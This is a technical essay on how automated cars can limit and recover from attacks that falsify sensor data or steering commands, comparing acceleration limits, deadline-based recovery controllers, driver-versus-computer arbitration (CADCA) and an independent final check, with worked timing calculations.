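A limit on lateral acceleration slows every false steering command, whether or not anything notices it. Because the time to leave the lane is √(2*d*/*a*), halving the limit multiplies that time by √2, or about 1.4. Unfortunately, a genuine emergency swerve then takes 1.4 times as long too. This table assumes a car with 0.9 metres to spare in its lane, and an obstacle that it must move two metres sideways to avoid:

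| Lateral acceleration allowed | Time for a false command to take the car out of its lane | Distance needed to swerve at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.55 s | 23 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.77 s | 32 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.10 s | 45 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 1.55 s | 64 m |

At the lowest limit, steering around an obstacle takes 64 metres, the same distance as stopping from 100 km/h at 6 m/s², so the car gains nothing by steering. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and leaving reaction time aside, a car limited to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration can swerve past, but one limited to 1.5 m/s² cannot and would hit the pedestrian at 61 km/h if it braked instead. The pooled estimate of the risk of death at that speed is over 50%.

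Designers could relax the steering limit when a second sensor confirms the obstacle. An attacker would then have to deceive both sensors to make the car steer more sharply.

Limits on acceleration gain less time. In the forward case, false acceleration of 2 m/s² causes a collision after 3.4 seconds, and halving it delays the collision only to 3.8 seconds, because the gap was already closing. Starting ten metres further back helps slightly more, giving 4.0 seconds. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows mathematically that, to guarantee safety, a system must keep a margin from the unsafe boundary before any attack begins. For a car, that means staying in the middle of the lane and leaving a longer gap.

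Another approach is to assume that the software may already be compromised and restart it regularly. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), a safety controller calculates how long the system can safely run before the next restart. Whatever commands an attacker sends in that time, the controller must still be able to recover the system after the restart. Protected hardware holds the restart time.

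This is hard to achieve in a fast car. In the 3 m/s² lane departure, a correction as strong as the attack must begin within 0.55 seconds, so the running time and the restart together must take no longer than that. A computer that needs a second to restart would be too slow even if it restarted continuously. As *REPOSE* (2026) explains, a system can tolerate a restart delay if its physical inertia covers it, but a car at motorway speed has little sideways inertia to spare.

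### How quickly each response takes effect

Suppose a steering attack would take the car out of its lane in 1.5 seconds. To keep the car in its lane, a correction as strong as the attack must begin within 1.06 seconds (1.5/√2). If detection takes 0.3 seconds, 0.76 seconds remain to begin the correction. In the forward case, where braking at 6 m/s² must begin within 2.2 seconds, the same detection time leaves 1.9 seconds.

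| Response | Time before it takes effect | Steering attack (0.76 s left) | Forward case (1.9 s left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect sensor | One or two frames | In time, if another sensor sees the lane | In time, if another sensor measures the gap |
| Estimate the car's state from earlier data | Milliseconds for a simple model | In time, but reliable only briefly | In time, but reliable only briefly |
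| Switch to a simpler controller | About 0.01 s in one prototype | In time | In time |
| Brake | About 0.35 s | In time, but does not keep the car in its lane | In time |
| Hand over to the driver | 0.8 s at best to steer, 1.8–2.8 s to brake | Too late | In time only for the fastest drivers |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | About 9 s for a gentle stop | Too late on its own | Too late on its own |

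The car must know which sensor is false before it can ignore it. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, argues that an alarm alone is not enough. The car also has to work out which components the attacker has corrupted and when the attack began, so that it knows which data it can still trust. This diagnosis takes additional time, which the table does not include.

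The prototype steering system by Kaihara and colleagues switched to its standby controller in 10 milliseconds, but that controller runs the same computation as the main one. A fallback for attacks should be different and much simpler. It might use a separate camera and radar only to stay in the lane and keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers could then check its behaviour far more thoroughly than that of a large driving model. It would drive worse, but that matters little if it drives for only a few seconds.

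Braking does little to keep a car in its lane during a steering attack. If the front wheels stay at the same angle, the car follows roughly the same curve at any speed, so it leaves its lane at about the same place. In an attack at 60 mph (97 km/h), the car reaches that place after 40 metres. If it starts braking at 6 m/s² after 0.65 seconds, it gets there in 1.6 seconds instead of 1.5, travelling at 76 km/h instead of 97. The crash is less severe, but only a steering correction can prevent it.

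A minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue safely. From 100 km/h, stopping at a gentle 3 m/s² takes 9.3 seconds and 129 metres, and the car has to steer correctly all the way. It can therefore begin this stop only after one of the faster responses has restored control.

### Recovery with a deadline

Security researchers have paid much more attention to detecting attacks than to responding to them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, cite a review of 32 surveys on the security of cyber-physical systems (physical processes controlled by computers). Only eight described any response to an attack. The most common proposal is to ignore the sensors giving false readings, estimate the missing values and let the normal controller continue.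 But this controller may correct the car's course or speed too gently to finish in time, or put the car in a dangerous state on the way.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, therefore use a separate recovery controller that works to a deadline:

1. During normal operation, the system records its estimated states and its commands. It trusts a record only once it is older than the detector's longest possible delay.
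2. When the detector raises an alarm and dates the start of the attack, the system takes the last state from before that time. It then calculates the present state from the recorded commands.
3. It projects this state forward, assuming that the command stays as it was when the alarm came. The deadline is the last step before the projection touches an unsafe state.
4. It computes commands that bring the system into a target range by the deadline without passing through an unsafe state. The commands also hold it there for a while, so that there is time to reset the sensors.

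The projection uses a linear model:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *v*ₜ

Here *x* is the state, *u* the command, and *v* a disturbance of unknown but limited size. The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the state and the command affect the next state. Because *v* is unknown, the projection gives a range of possible states that grows with every step. In the last stage, the controller minimises a sum of penalties for deviating from the target and for using large commands, which makes the recovery smooth.

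Suppose the method is applied to lane keeping, where false steering accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² and the detector detects this after 0.3 seconds. Without a correction, the car would cross the line 1.34 seconds after the attack began, so the deadline is 1.04 seconds after detection. Steering back equally hard stops the drift in another 0.3 seconds, when the car is only 9 centimetres from the middle of the lane.

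If detection takes 0.8 seconds, only 0.54 seconds remain before the deadline. Even if the controller steers back at 3 m/s², the car will still be 31 centimetres off centre by then. If the target range extends only 20 centimetres from the centre, the method finds no solution, even though steering back at only 1 m/s² would have stopped the car 26 centimetres short of the line. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that any recovery their method finds is guaranteed to work on the model, but that it may miss one that exists. When the method finds none, a car would need a simpler rule, such as steering back towards the centre as hard as its limits allow.

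Simulations tested the new method against three attacks on each of five systems, including a turning vehicle, an aircraft and a quadcopter. Without recovery, the system reached an unsafe state in 5 of the 15 cases. An older recovery method without a deadline was too slow in 8. The new method recovered the systems in time, and it computed the commands for the vehicle in less than 2 milliseconds. But the vehicle model had only one variable, the difference in speed between two wheels, so this is little guide to the computing time for a full model of a car. For the quadcopter, which has 12 variables, the method took 25 to 39 milliseconds, longer than the 20 milliseconds between commands. It allows for this delay by planning from a slightly later start.

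Uncertainty about the system's movement limits the method more than computing time does. When the researchers increased the disturbance to the quadcopter sevenfold, the deadline hardly changed, but the period over which they could plan a guaranteed recovery fell from 4.2 seconds to 0.46 seconds. With an eightfold increase, they found no solution. Gusts of wind or a wet road could have a similar effect on a car.

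The method also depends on the detector and covers only false sensor data. An attacker who replaces commands on their way to the steering could replace the recovery commands too. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) deals with attacks on commands and requires the recovery to avoid both unsafe states and states in which the attacker could interfere again. A car that responds to a forged command by waiting for instructions over the same compromised connection would break this rule.

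### When the driver and the computer disagree

Many safety functions have a fixed priority. Emergency braking, for example, can override the driver when it detects an obstacle. In *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen and Shin (2026) cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about fixed priority. An automatic anti-stall system had priority over the pilots and relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the pilots could not disable the system in time. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors and never overrides the pilots by itself, but this gives up some of the protection against human error.

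Chen and Shin's alternative, CADCA, compares the driver's command with the computer's and executes whichever is safer in the current situation, so neither has fixed priority. It does not fully trust any source of data, including the car's own sensors and the position reports that other cars send by radio.

CADCA first checks small, overlapping groups of values against the laws of motion. For example, a vehicle's change of position should match its reported speed, and the measured distance between two cars should match their positions. If a group fails, at least one of its values must be false. Several explanations may fit the same failures, so CADCA uses six algorithms to find plausible ones. One algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest false values, another for the one with the fewest compromised vehicles, and a third assumes that the car's own data are correct. For each explanation,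 CADCA replaces the suspect values with estimates from the remaining data to produce a "local view", a possible version of what is happening around the car.

It then predicts the time to collision for every combination of command and local view. A command counts as unsafe if this time is too short in any view. The minimum is at least 4.5 seconds, which Chen and Shin take as the time a driver needs for a smooth transition. The choice follows three rules:

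- If both commands are safe, the driver's command applies.
- If only one is safe, CADCA executes that one.
- If neither is safe, it executes the one with the longer time to collision in the most likely view.

CADCA estimates which view is most likely from its record of how often each vehicle's data have looked false. It treats vehicles that have just come into range as untrusted.

Chen and Shin tested CADCA in more than 15,700 simulated cases. The 98% success rate in their abstract applies to rear-end situations, not to all of these cases. Success meant rejecting a command that would have led to a collision:

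| Situation | One false value | Another vehicle's reports consistently false | Own sensors impaired as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | Over 98% | Over 92% | 90–98% |
| Unsafe lane change | At least 93% | 42–64% | 50–94% |
| Possible side collision | Over 98% | Over 92% | 95–100% |
| Junction | Over 98% | 42–64% | 100% |

When another vehicle's false reports agree with each other, CADCA has little evidence of what that vehicle is doing. This matters most when the vehicle is turning or changing lanes.

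The last column is puzzling because CADCA did better at junctions against the stronger attack. In lane changes, it also did better when the sensors detected only 10% of objects (72–94%) than when they detected 90% (50–67%). Small samples may explain part of this. All the lane-change rates in this test are multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests as few as 18 cases per setting, so some individual results are quite uncertain even though the overall total is large.

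With 50 vehicles nearby, CADCA took 33 milliseconds to make a decision on a 2016 laptop. That is fast enough to respond to a steering attack that takes 1.5 seconds, but the tests covered only collisions between vehicles. Chen and Shin note that CADCA could use other measures of risk. It would need a measure that covers guardrails and lane edges before it could stop the attack on the left-hand bend.

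CADCA also cannot generate a better command. If the computer is accelerating towards a queue and the driver is doing nothing, it can only choose the less dangerous of the two. It needs a fallback controller to supply a safe alternative.

### When the response causes the harm

Software often responds to a security violation by shutting down. Li, Wang and Zhang point out in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that this is unacceptable in a system that must keep controlling something physical. Kaihara and colleagues calculated that a car that lost its steering on a motorway bend would cross the lane marking in about a second, so shutting down the driving software could cause the crash the attacker wanted.

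Attackers can also force needless stops by setting off the detector, so the car should respond in proportion to the evidence. If it only stops accelerating at the first suspicious frames, and slows at 1 m/s² for one second, it loses 3.6 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² for the same second would slow it by 22 km/h with traffic close behind. The car can brake harder if a second sensor confirms the danger. This caution delays the response to real attacks, which is easier to accept when the hazard is three seconds away than when it is one.

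People's interventions can be harmful too. In 2022 simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the driver's reaction to false acceleration often created a new hazard. When the attack combined false braking with false steering, the car never crashed if the driver did nothing, but it crashed in 17 of 240 runs when the driver intervened, even though intervening averted the original hazard in 170. A real driver might do better, but the result shows that a defence can reduce hazards and still add crashes.

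A safety controller that is always active can also make a car too cautious to be useful. Interfuser's controller restricts the commands that the driving model may issue, and its caution made Interfuser run out of time even without an attack. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller with Interfuser's better resistance to attacks. Interfuser scored higher than Transfuser in 13 of the 18 attacked settings and lower in four, but the two models differ in other ways, and nobody tested Interfuser without its controller.

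The car could keep its most cautious behaviour for emergencies. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller after an alarm, with actions computed in advance, such as parking safely, but leave this to future work. This would let the car drive normally most of the time, but it would again depend on the detector to raise the alarm.

### Cars with and without a driver

In a supervised car, the backup controller only has to keep the car in its lane and away from other vehicles until the driver takes over. Chen and Shin use 2.6 seconds as the driver's reaction time in an emergency. The driver must also be able to override the backup easily in case it is wrong. OpenPilot, for example, lets the driver override its steering with little extra force on the wheel.

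A driverless car has to bring itself to a stop, which takes longer than a handover and needs better data. Suppose it loses all its trusted sensors on a straight road and continues on its last estimate, which has its direction wrong by half a degree. If it has 0.9 metres to spare before the lane line, it crosses the line after 103 metres. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² from 100 km/h takes 129 metres, so the car ends up partly outside its lane. A hard stop at 6 m/s² takes 64 metres and leaves the car 0.56 metres off centre, still within the lane but more likely to be hit from behind.

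The same estimate would be good enough in a supervised car if the driver took over within 2.6 seconds, because the car covers only 72 metres in that time. A driverless car that has to stop gently, or get to the hard shoulder, therefore needs at least one working sensor that the attack has not affected. It also needs to choose where to stop, because stopping in its current lane can leave passengers in the middle of fast traffic, as happened in the Wuhan stoppage.

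Who should have priority also depends on whether a person is supervising the car. A supervising person is an independent source of information, and a system that can overrule them may repeat the 737 MAX failure. A driverless car has no second command for CADCA to compare, so the backup controller has to provide one.

### An independent final check

The last check should run just before the actuators, on hardware the attacker cannot alter. OpenPilot's hardware interface may not meet this standard. Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker could switch off its checks or change a command after it has passed them.

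It also needs its own data. Chen and Shin propose running CADCA separately from the driving software and protecting it with digital signatures and memory checks. This makes it independent of faults in the driving software. But they designed it to work without additional sensors, to avoid extra cost, so false sensor data can still affect it. Interfuser's safety controller is even less independent, because it relies on a map of objects that the driving model produces. When continuous blur corrupted the images used to make that map, Interfuser completed only 9% of the route.

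The final check can use the same idea as the restart method and accept any command from which the backup controller could still recover the car, so it does not have to decide whether an attack is under way. If the car is drifting sideways at speed *w* and the backup can steer back with acceleration *a*ᵦ, the car will drift a further *w*²/(2*a*ᵦ) before it stops drifting. The check hands control to the backup just before this distance plus the drift during the handover exceeds the room left in the lane.

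For a car with 0.9 metres to spare and a backup that takes over in 0.1 seconds and steers back at 3 m/s², this gives:

| False lateral acceleration | Car leaves its lane after | Check must take control within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.34 s | 1.06 s |
| 3 m/s² | 0.77 s | 0.45 s |

Until then, the driving software can steer freely, so this check interferes less than a low fixed limit. It also catches small commands that pass every fixed limit but slowly push the car out of its lane. However, it would block a genuine swerve into the next lane unless its own sensors showed the obstacle and a free space beside it.

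The calculation depends on the check having the correct lane position. Using a separate camera protects this information from malicious code in the driving computer, but false lane lines projected onto the road could mislead both cameras. The check would need another source of lane position to withstand that attack, such as a lidar that detects the guardrail or a stored map combined with a trusted estimate of the car's position.
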